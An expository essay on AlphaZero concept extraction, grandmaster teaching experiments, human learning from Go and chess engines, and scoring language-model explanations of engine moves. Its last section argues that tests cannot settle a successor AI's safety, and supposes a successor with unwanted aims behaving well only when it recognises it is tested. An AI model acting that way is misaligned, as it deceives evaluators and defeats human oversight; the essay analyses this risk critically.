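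Before looking for specific concepts, the researchers checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack. They ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned. (The vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) span one direction, and adding (0, 1) makes two.) In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and those from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857, a difference of about 5%. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions from AlphaZero's games spanned slightly fewer directions than the human ones, so the difference can't be explained by AlphaZero's positions being more varied.

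This is weak evidence that AlphaZero knows things grandmasters do not. A direction may not correspond to an idea, and the extra directions could come from types of position that grandmasters rarely reach but would handle well. The count did help the researchers choose to concentrate on these two layers.

### From a disagreement to a vector

To find knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training, the researchers compared two versions 75 Elo points apart. With that lead, the stronger version would be expected to score about 0.61 against the weaker one. (A footnote in the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives 0.68, which would correspond to about 131 points.) They searched AlphaZero's games for positions where the two versions' policy outputs favored different moves.

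The researchers hoped that when two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, the stronger version did so because of something it had learned. The difference alone doesn't prove this, because two versions may favor different moves that are equally good, as McGrath and colleagues' networks did in the Ruy Lopez.

AlphaZero then searched each position as it would during a game. The researchers compared the line of play it rated best with a worse line from the same search, one that it rated lower or explored less often. They ignored pairs of lines that looked about equally good, because AlphaZero's choice between them might be arbitrary.

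Each line is a sequence of positions. Call the network's activations at step t of the chosen line z⁺ₜ, and those at step t of the worse line z⁻ₜ. A concept is a vector v with one weight for each activation, and its score for a position is v·z, the same kind of weighted sum that a linear probe uses. The researchers looked for the v that

minimizes |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|,

subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t,

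where d is the number of activations in the layer. In layer 19, d is 16,384. As with the probes, minimizing the sum keeps v sparse. Taken literally, the condition would also allow a v consisting entirely of zeros, so a working version has to require a gap of some fixed size between the two scores.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, each line has two steps, and the required gap is 1 (all the numbers are invented).

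| | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |
| Step 2 | (5, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | (3, 1, −2) |

Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives gaps of 1 and 1.5, and its weights add up to 0.5. The vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) also works, with a gap of 1 at both steps, but its weights add up to 1.5, so the method picks (0.5, 0, 0). If the first activation measured how much space White controls, the concept would be something like "gain space". The calculation neither requires nor provides this interpretation.

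Some plans are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added worse lines that branch off later in the chosen line, up to five steps before its end, because more conditions leave fewer vectors that fit by accident.

A serious problem with this method is that a vector can fit by accident. A line of ten positions gives at most a few dozen conditions, and with 16,384 weights to adjust, some vector will nearly always satisfy them, even if the chosen line was good for reasons specific to that position. Finding a vector is therefore little evidence of a concept. The researchers had first tested the method on known concepts and found that it could recover them from little data, but a new concept has no known answer to check the result against.

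They therefore looked for other positions in which the same vector v scored AlphaZero's chosen line at least as high as a worse line at every step. They call these positions prototypes. If v captures a real idea, a student should be able to learn something from some prototypes that helps with the others.

### What the filters removed

Schut and colleagues first tested this with AlphaZero as both teacher and student. The student was the latest version from training that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained it to reproduce the teacher's move probabilities on some of a concept's prototypes, then counted how often the two agreed on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

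In the published examples, the student was a version of AlphaZero from 16,000 steps into training. After 50 passes through a small set of prototype positions, it agreed with the teacher on new prototypes about as often as a version that had trained by self-play for another 10,000 to 250,000 steps. Students trained on random positions improved much less. But students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions. The prototypes may have been good training material in general, so it is less certain that they taught one specific idea.

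This teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidates, but that doesn't mean all of them were unteachable. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the requirement that the student agree with the teacher less than 20% of the time. A candidate could therefore be removed because the student, a weaker version of AlphaZero, already agreed with the teacher too often. Others may have applied to only one position or taught the student nothing useful.

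A novelty score then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The researchers took the main directions of the activations from human games and tried to rebuild the concept vector from the first k of them, then did the same with directions from AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (squared error using k human directions) − (squared error using k AlphaZero directions).

The researchers kept a concept if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. Novelty is the error left after approximating the concept with the k main human directions, minus the error left after using the k main AlphaZero directions. In an invented example with k = 1, the concept is (0.6, 0.8), the main human direction is (1, 0) and the main AlphaZero direction is (0.8, 0.6). The best multiple of the human direction leaves a squared error of 0.64, and the best multiple of AlphaZero's leaves about 0.08. The novelty is about 0.56,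 so the concept passes for k = 1.

The novelty filter removes concepts that human games describe at least as well as AlphaZero's games do for some k. It doesn't directly test whether any player knows the idea. A plan that grandmasters know well but rarely get a chance to play could still pass. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gave its directions an advantage in the comparison.

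Out of 10,000 candidates, the teachability step would remove 9,760 and the novelty score about 65 more. That leaves about 175, or 1.7%.

### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky wrote about tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. Schut and colleagues hoped that the very best players could learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge this way, so they recruited four grandmasters who had each held some kind of world championship title. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post about the preprint, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already worked with DeepMind on AlphaZero, so at least one participant knew its style well.

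In phase 1, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they studied AlphaZero's best lines for the same puzzles. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 at random, and never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. Each grandmaster had a different set of concepts, 13 in all.

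| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In the last row, the fourth grandmaster's change from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a gain of about 9 percentage points, but Schut and colleagues report 6. The preprint gives this player's final score as 44%, which is 7 of 16 and would make the gain 6 points. Either way, the player solved one more puzzle than before.

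### Checking the standard error

Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept on average, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average is right, since 11 more puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error looks much too small.

The published counts are enough to work out the smallest possible value. Two concepts got worse, by at least one puzzle each, so the eight that improved must have gained at least 13 puzzles between them for the total to be 11. The changes are least spread out if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one, three stayed the same and two lost one. The standard deviation is then 1.14, and the standard error is

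1.14 / √13 ≈ 0.32.

Any other set of changes that fits the counts gives a larger value. The square of 0.32 is 0.10, so the printed figure might be a variance that nobody took the square root of, but this is only a guess.

With the corrected standard error, the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven. If the teaching had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time according to a standard t-test, and more often if the changes were less even than in the best case. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 more puzzles out of four. The evidence is weaker under a cruder test that only counts how many concepts went up or down. If ups and downs were equally likely, at least eight of ten would go up about 5.5% of the time.

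The first grandmaster also contributed almost half the gain. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and luck alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven.

These calculations treat the concepts, or even the individual puzzles, as independent, although the same player solved several of them in one sitting or series of sittings. The grandmasters probably did better in phase 3, but how much better is very uncertain. Schut and colleagues call for a larger study before anyone draws statistical conclusions, and they describe this one as "preliminary" in the abstract on their group page.

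### Did they learn the concepts or the examiner?

Even if the improvement was real, the grandmasters may not have learned any of the 13 concepts. In phase 2 they saw a dozen or more solutions, many of them quiet moves or unusual sacrifices. They could have concluded that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles and looked for something stranger in phase 3.

Schut and colleagues accept that this kind of priming may explain part of the gain, but argue that top players are less likely to need the hint because they always look for surprising moves. That is reasonable for ordinary analysis, but these players solved only a quarter of the puzzles at first, so they had plenty of room to benefit from knowing what sort of answer to look for.

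A control group that saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped. Even with only four players, the researchers could have tested each one on concepts that another player had studied. If the players improved just as much on those, they must have learned something general. The researchers did use a control with their AI students, and the students trained on random positions also improved, though much less. With the grandmasters, they chose to cover more concepts instead, because each puzzle took a lot of time and nobody knew in advance which concepts people could learn.

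Splitting the puzzles at random kept phase 3 from being systematically easier than phase 1, but with four puzzles per concept, chance could easily have made it less difficult.

### Provoking a pawn with 9.Bg5

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural developing move with the bishop. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. Black chases the bishop away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

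This small difference matters four moves later. In AlphaZero's line, Black castles, the players trade knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn there. Black's other knight then moves to g4, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. White takes the knight with a pawn at move 13, lets the bishop capture the queen, and then takes the bishop.

White has given up a queen, worth 9 points, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth 7 together. White is still better with Black's pawn on h6, because Black's king is exposed and White can keep developing. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were on h7.

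Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness is an old idea. They see the novelty in how AlphaZero combines it with a queen sacrifice that brings an advantage only in the long run. The Lichess blogger isn't convinced that the grandmasters lacked a concept here, and argues that people often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject the move because they miss something in the variations. On this view, AlphaZero found moves that the grandmasters missed mainly because it calculates better. The blogger also points to a simpler benefit of 9.Bg5, which is that Black's plan of advancing the f-pawn is less effective with the pawn on h6.

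The blogger's argument is hard to refute in this example. A player who saw the whole line would prefer 9.Bg5 without any new concept, and a player who didn't would have little reason to. The best answer is that strong players use concepts to decide what to calculate. Players rarely examine a line that loses the queen for two minor pieces unless they suspect it might work, and a feel for how much the pawn on h6 weakens the king could lead them to suspect it. The experiment can't distinguish a better feel from deeper calculation, because both lead to the same move.

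In a quite different puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move that prepares, among other things, a pawn sacrifice on b4, right in front of White's own king. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the queen move useful and the pawn advance "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical ideas against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, often while improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description would fit many good chess plans, and they admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. To clarify the concept, they fitted a graph that links AlphaZero's concepts to known ones, and found links to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces. These links give a rough idea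 of the concept, but a player couldn't use them to choose between 9.Bg5 and 9.Be3.

### A concept that did not get across

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* also gives an example of a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. AlphaZero's moves in the puzzles for this concept include 33.g4 and 18.a4, pawn advances on opposite sides of the board at different stages of a game. The common idea is hard to work out from the moves alone. The player would have to find it in the plans behind them, using four examples mixed in with those of other concepts, with none of the concepts named or described.

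The concept may have been too difficult, or the puzzles may have shared a pattern in AlphaZero's activations but no idea that a person could use. The player may also have learned something and been unlucky. Suppose that teaching raised the chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50% for all 13 concepts. With four puzzles before and four after, each concept would still have about a 34% chance of showing no improvement. We would then expect four or five such concepts, which is consistent with the five in the study.

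Luck can also produce improvements. If teaching had done nothing and the chance had stayed at 25%, about a third of the concepts would have improved anyway. Eight improved, which is more than that, but there is no way to tell which improvements reflect learning. The result for any single concept, including the rise from none to two in the 9.Bg5 example, is therefore very weak evidence about whether the grandmaster learned it.

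### What "learned" can mean here

Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved when the player found AlphaZero's move but, according to the preprint, marked that move wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. This makes lucky guesses less of a problem, but somebody had to judge the players' explanations. If a puzzle had a second move that was nearly as good, a player who chose it would also have failed because it wasn't AlphaZero's move.

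At most, the study could show that, after studying examples, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. This is more than memorizing answers but less than understanding, which also includes being able to say why a move is good. The players wrote down their thoughts on individual moves, but nobody asked them to state a concept, and neither they nor the researchers had a correct description to compare their answers with.

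A grandmaster who had learned one of these concepts might therefore be in the same position as the Go professionals who have a better feel for moves like AlphaGo's move 37 but can't put it into words. That feel could still help a grandmaster play, but it would be less useful for checking AlphaZero's choices, because someone who acquired it by copying AlphaZero would tend to agree with AlphaZero even when it was wrong.

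Later researchers have kept the test of new positions. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, use it to score explanations in words, which are still hard to produce. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose changing the teaching. They imagine a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that would talk with a player, work out what the player already understands, and choose puzzles just beyond that level. Been Kim also worked on the grandmaster study, so their proposal is more a plan for extending that study than an independent assessment of it. Schut and colleagues had suggested the simpler step of letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejects them. In the study, players saw only part of its search and had a fixed amount of time.

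Other researchers would find parts of the study hard to repeat. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, so anyone could give them to new players and add the control group that the original study lacked. But they did not release AlphaZero's code or games, or the grandmasters' individual answers, so outsiders can't rerun the search for concepts on AlphaZero or check how the answers were marked. Lomasov and colleagues also note that the analysis covered only standard chess. It is not known whether the concepts would help anyone in Chess960.

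The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) builds on the distinction between M and H by dividing the machine's own concepts into those people could learn with effort or a good explanation and "Alien Concepts", which would have no workable translation into human terms. Eight improvements out of 13 can't establish that the alien share is small, because the 13 came from the 1.7% of candidates that had passed both filters.

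Those filters could not reliably exclude alien concepts, because the student in the teachability step was an earlier AlphaZero, which might easily learn something that no person could. If such a concept reached the grandmasters, it would probably be among the five that showed no improvement, and nobody could distinguish it from a learnable concept on which the grandmasters happened to do badly.

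## How well can engine moves be explained to people today?

Very few players have studied concepts taken from AlphaZero's network. Most have learned from engines by trying the engines' moves and keeping the ones that worked. In Go, this changed professional play within a few years.

### Better openings after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured the change using 5.86 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each position, they had KataGo choose its own move, and then compared its estimates of the player's winning chances after the two moves. Their quality score is

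100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move leaves a 52% chance of winning and the player's leaves 49%, the score is 97.

The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Players also began to make novel moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues counted a move as novel if it was the first in its game to make the sequence so far different from every earlier game in their database. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

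Novelty's direct contribution to the improvement must be small, although the study's title suggests that novelty was the cause. Each game has only one novel move, so an extra half point on that move adds less than 0.01 points to the average over 60 moves. Shin and colleagues leave the cause open.

The earlier *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) gives a better idea of how players learned. It covers 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to March 2020. For 19 months after the Seoul match, players could see AlphaGo's moves but could not use the program, and their play barely improved. Their play improved after October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero appeared. Study tools built on such programs showed win rates and likely continuations for any move a player wanted to try. Professionals whose military service kept them from using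 the programs did not improve.

Shin and colleagues conclude that players learn from an AI's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone. But the tools gave players numbers and variations, without explaining the reasons in words. Players could also use the tools to analyze their own positions as often as they liked, so the extra practice may have mattered as much as the kind of information. The comparison with players in the military can't separate these two effects, because those players had neither the practice nor the information.

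### Copying or comprehension?

Better moves don't prove the player understands more. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online tournament game and later confessed. Over her first 50 moves, she gave up an average of 1.02 percentage points per move relative to the engine's choice, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 games.

Most professionals improved without help during the game, but they could have memorized the engine's moves beforehand. In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues tested whether memorization explained the improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had diverged from every earlier game in the database, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better. The replies players made just after an opponent first left KataGo's preferred line improved as well.

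These results count against the idea that players were reciting whole openings. They are weaker evidence against other kinds of copying. A Go player can memorize a sequence for one corner and use it when the rest of the board is new. A move that isn't KataGo's top-ranked move may be its second, or the top-ranked move of another program the player used at home. Players can also prepare for an opponent's most common deviations. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorization can't be the whole explanation.

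The 2020 study found no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140, where positions repeat less and fights become more complicated. So professionals seem to have become better at judging openings, including positions they haven't seen before, but this improvement doesn't extend to the whole game. Neither study collected players' explanations of their moves, so we can't tell from the data whether any of them could have taught this judgement to others in words.

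What people learn from a machine also depends on what it shows them. *Training With AI*, a study of early chess computers, found that the computers helped people who had few human training partners. But training with them did not teach those players how to exploit human mistakes.

### A smaller effect in chess

Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta looked for AlphaZero's influence on the best chess players. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they found that at least Magnus Carlsen, who achieved the highest classical rating in history, learned and adopted new ideas from it. The economist Tyler Cowen, commenting on the study, lists a few such ideas, including advancing the h-pawn more often, valuing a pawn on h6 more highly, and occasionally putting the queen in the corner on a1. He doubts that they explain much of Carlsen's unbeaten 2019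 and thinks finding good players through the internet did far more to raise the general standard of play.

Carlsen said in June 2019 that he had become "a very different player in terms of style", but a new style doesn't necessarily produce better moves. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) analyzed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that quality had risen steadily for four decades, with no significant extra gain yet from neural-network engines. Their introduction contradicts their abstract, however, by claiming a marked improvement in the late 2010s. Chess professionals had already been using very strong engines for years, while Go professionals had nothing comparable before AlphaGo, so the Go players probably had more left to learn.

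Ratings can't settle the matter. Ben-Moshe and Genesove point out in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* that ratings depend on results against other rated players, so they need not change if everyone improves together. Much stronger neural-network engines became free in the autumn of 2020. By the end of 2021, the share of draws in classical chess had risen by about four percentage points, but the distribution of ratings had changed little.

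Anyone can copy the h-pawn's advance, but an explanation helps a player judge when it is useful. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, who wrote a book about AlphaZero's games, connected the advance with the opponent's castled king, because a pawn on h6 restricts that king's movement. A player who knows this can see that the advance is less useful when the king is on the other side of the board. Sadler and Regan had to study the games to work this out, and researchers are now trying to get language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to produce such explanations automatically.

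### Scoring an explanation on unseen positions

In October 2026, Press and Golubev published a way to score these explanations. They ask a language model why Stockfish prefers one move to another, then test whether the stated reason holds in positions the model hasn't seen.

The researchers took 100 positions from master games in which the best move gives an advantage of roughly one pawn and the alternative loses it. Stockfish then played out several continuations after each move. Positions that kept the advantage after the best move are positives, and positions after the weaker move are negatives. Near misses look much like positives because they also follow the best move for a while, but then the player with the advantage plays a weaker move and loses it.

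Press and Golubev give the model four positives and four negatives, but no near misses. The model has to give its reason as a motif, a feature that is either present or absent, and write a short program to detect it. They then run the program on eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight near misses. The motif should be present in the positives and absent from the other two groups. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies.

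In one position, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the second-best is a queen capture on b5. A proposed motif, "Black has a pawn on d6", seems to tell the two moves apart because it is true of the positive board and false of the negative one. However, the pawn can't be enough to explain the advantage, because it is still on d6 on the near-miss board, where the advantage has gone. If the same thing happened on all the test boards, accuracy would be 100% on the positive boards, 100% on the negative boards and 0% on the near-miss boards, and the motif would score 0 despite an average accuracy of 67%.

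The models often gave reasons of this kind. For one position, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave the reason that White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. That was also true of all eight near misses, so the reason scored 0. The models occasionally did much better. A motif from Claude Opus 5 that required an advanced white pawn and no black bishop or knight in White's half of the board scored 87.5%.

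### A list of motifs prepared in advance

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has the model build a list of motifs before it explains any particular move. The model proposes one motif at a time, and a program checks it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The program keeps a motif if it is over one percentage point more common in winning positions than in losing ones and doesn't overlap too much with a better motif. The list is complete after 100 proposals. To explain a move, BinProp picks the motifs that best fit the example positions, giving more weight to those that separate winning from losing positions well in general.

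The table gives the average scores with direct prompting and then with BinProp, for four of the eight models tested.

| Model | Chess | Go | Draughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% → 29.6% | 15.9% → 31.4% | 35.5% → 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9% → 29.1% | 19.0% → 30.1% | 42.5% → 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% → 20.5% | 24.5% → 30.0% | 39.3% → 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% → 21.4% | 5.1% → 14.9% | 13.0% → 35.2% |

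All eight models improved in chess, by an average of 15.7 points, although DeepSeek's gain was small enough to be luck. Fable 5 got worse in draughts. It isn't clear which parts of BinProp help. In shorter runs, three of the four best chess models did better when they proposed motifs without any feedback. But checking that a motif fits the example positions clearly mattered, since skipping it cut the score of another model, Qwen3.5, from 17.8% to 1.6%.

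Tossing a coin for each position would get about half of each group right, and the lowest of the three group accuracies would average about 35%, which is higher than any average in the chess results. A simple rule, such as one based on the pawn on d6, can't score this way because it gives the same answer on a whole family of similar boards and often gets them all wrong. A score of 29.6% therefore doesn't mean that three in ten explanations were right. It is safer to use the scores to compare methods, but a complicated rule may score slightly higher just because its answer changes more often between similar boards. This may help Fable 5, since 19 of its 20 motifs combine several ideas.

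The score also doesn't measure how much an explanation tells a student. A motif that added up enough features to imitate Stockfish's evaluation would score very well, but a student would learn little more from it than that the position is good. The second motif Fable 5 proposed, a "positional edge at level material", came close to this. It is based on mobility, pressure on the king, passed pawns and several other things, and it raised the model's score by 18.7 points. BinProp partly makes up for this by recording which conditions a position met and naming the pieces and squares involved.

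The test can also be too strict. Having two bishops may be part of a player's advantage, but the player can keep both bishops and still lose the advantage through an unrelated mistake. The bishops would then count as a poor explanation by this test.

Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37. They compared it with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, playing out eight moves after each, and found three motifs that appeared only after move 37. These motifs describe how the positions differ but don't show that move 37 was better, and in a list of dozens of motifs, a few will often differ by chance.

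### Fifteen titled players

Press and Golubev tested whether people prefer the higher-scoring explanations by surveying 15 titled chess players, none of them a grandmaster. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same model, one from direct prompting and one from BinProp. The players chose the explanation that better explained why one position was better for White or Black, without knowing the methods or the scores.

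Players chose BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of 232 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%. The interval includes 50%, so the test doesn't establish that players in general prefer BinProp. The interval would have been about 54% to 66% if the answers had been independent, but each player answered many questions and several players answered the same ones. Two players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

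The results were clearer on questions where at least three quarters of the players agreed. On these, they chose the higher-scoring explanation 68.4% of the time (interval 51.4% to 84.0%), which is some evidence that the score reflects something strong players value. But this result excludes the questions on which they disagreed, and the interval for BinProp's own lead on the high-agreement questions still includes 50%.

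Unlike the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study, the players did not have to choose moves in new positions afterwards, so their preferences also don't show whether they learned from the explanations. Press and Golubev ran a similar test on a computer, using sets of ten motifs to choose the better of two continuations. Sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often (a correlation of 0.66). The motifs therefore contain useful information about chess, but nobody has shown that a person can use it while playing.

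### Useful and faithful explanations

An explanation is useful if it helps someone choose well in new positions. It is faithful if it describes what made the engine choose its move. Press and Golubev claim only that their explanations are useful. They write that their score measures how well an idea separates favourable from unfavourable positions, not whether it reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp uses Stockfish's moves and evaluations without examining its network.

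An explanation can be faithful to how an engine chose a move and still be useless to a person. A complete record of Stockfish's search would be exact, but it would contain millions of positions for every second of thinking. Simpler explanations can be useful even when they are unfaithful. In one example, BinProp notes that White's bishop on d3 and queen on a3 both attack squares near Black's king. A student can look for that in other games, even if nothing in Stockfish counts attacks this way.

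Usefulness is usually enough for a student, because Stockfish's evaluation of an ordinary position is nearly always good. It isn't enough when the engine is wrong. An engine labels BinProp's positions (KataGo, in the case of Go), so a motif scores well by agreeing with that engine, including its mistakes. Suppose that in many of the test positions KataGo had surrounded a small enemy group and wrongly evaluated its surrounding stones as safe. The motif "the player has surrounded a small enemy group" would then be common in positions labelled as winning, and could earn a high score. A student who trusted it would learn to surround small groups even when the surrounding stones could be captured.

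## Does the case for trusting results carry over from strength to safety?

It is tempting to judge a successor AI system, one that may replace the current system, the way players judged engines. The argument goes:

1. People were right to accept from results alone that game engines were stronger, without comprehension.
2. A developer can test a successor AI system too.
3. So the developer doesn't need comprehension to accept the successor.

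Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Results showed that engines were stronger, but the developer also wants to know whether the successor is safe. A safe successor would avoid causing serious harm, whether by mistake or by pursuing aims its developers never intended. The argument therefore needs the further premise that tests can settle questions of safety about as well as games settle questions of strength.

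### Knowing where the driver is going

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asks in *Belief in Intelligence* what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and he would guess the same next move for either. But his belief still lets him predict that Kasparov will win, and that prediction could turn out false.

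He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city unfamiliar to him. He can't predict a single turn, yet he is confident they will arrive. To be confident, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less able to predict its moves but more confident of the result. *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a greater-than-human intelligence. An editor rejected it, saying nobody could write such a story.

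Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer who knows only the rules gives each a 5% chance. An imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same chances. The observer makes the same predictions about each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, it has probably found something good, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably bad.

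Deep Blue's programmers could be confident that it would try to win because they knew how it searched and what it was searching for. They needed to know its aim as well as its ability. With a successor AI system, the aim is in doubt. If the friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport secretly wants him to miss his flight, the friend's driving skill won't help him. Greater ability makes a successor more useful if its aims are good, but more dangerous if they are bad.

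A track record can justify predicting a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, and argues that Kasparov's past wins are likewise reason enough to expect more. A long record is also some evidence of aims, since a player who keeps winning presumably wants to win. But it can't distinguish between two aims that have led to the same actions so far. A taxi driver who cares about his passengers and one who cares only about the fare will have the same record until somebody offers the second one more money to go elsewhere.

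Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the idea to agents that build their own successors. Such an agent can't work out everything a smarter successor will do. In tiling agents theory, the study of this problem, the agent instead has to reason about whatever the successor might choose, without naming particular actions. For example, it would have to show that the successor will only take actions the successor has good reason to think serve the original goal. As with games, nobody has to follow every choice a successor makes. But the developer still needs some reason to believe that the successor's aims are good, and no one has a proof of this kind for today's large neural networks.

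### What makes a game such a good test

Games are good tests of strength because they meet five conditions:

- The rules fully score the goal.
- Trials are cheap and failures are harmless.
- The test is the same situation as the use.
- The player gains nothing by acting differently when tested.
- Average performance is what matters.

The rules of chess determine who won, even if nobody watching understood the game, but no such rules determine whether a system is safe. Testers can score whether a system refuses to help with a poisoning, but only if they think to test for poisoning. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. A system that can run programs and send messages isn't confined to a game board.

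Accurate scores can also mislead. For example, a neural network was more accurate than other models at predicting which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a doctor had used the network to decide whom to send home, some patients with asthma could have died without that care.

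Failures in games do almost no harm. AlphaGo Zero's developers could let a bad network lose all 400 games of its gating match, but nobody can test whether a successor would cause a real disaster by letting it cause one. Developers can use simulations or small trials instead, but the safer they make a test, the less it usually resembles real use.

A gating match tests the candidate on Go, the same game it plays afterwards. Other systems often have to work in conditions that differ from the test. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes a network for reading X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine, not anything visible in the patient's body. A shortcut like this can improve a network's score on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and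 then fail when a hospital buys new equipment.

A Go program has nothing to gain by playing differently in a gating match than afterwards, but a successor with aims its developers would reject could gain a lot by behaving well during tests, because they would then deploy it. To behave differently in tests, it would need evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize that it is being tested.

As an invented example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a successor has dangerous aims, and suppose a safe successor always passes the tests. A pass lowers that chance to about 0.6% if a dangerous successor would pass 5% of the time, but only to about 9.5% if it would pass 95% of the time. In the second case, more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a dangerous successor would probably pass those too.

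Averages are fine for ratings because a program loses one point for a lost game, however badly it played. KataGo's weakness with rings of stones barely affected its rating. But suppose a successor to the current system saves a minute on each task and, once in a million tasks, destroys records that take 50,000 hours to restore. Over a million tasks, it would save about 16,700 hours and lose 50,000 on average. A test of 10,000 tasks would have only about a 1% chance of including the failure, so the successor would almost certainly look better than the current system.

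### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were above this limit, a run of that length without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. After 400 trials without a failure, the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's gating match, the limit is 0.75%. A system that handles a million requests a day could have a failure rate just below that and still fail about 7,500 times a day.

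The table shows roughly how many trials it takes to rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence.

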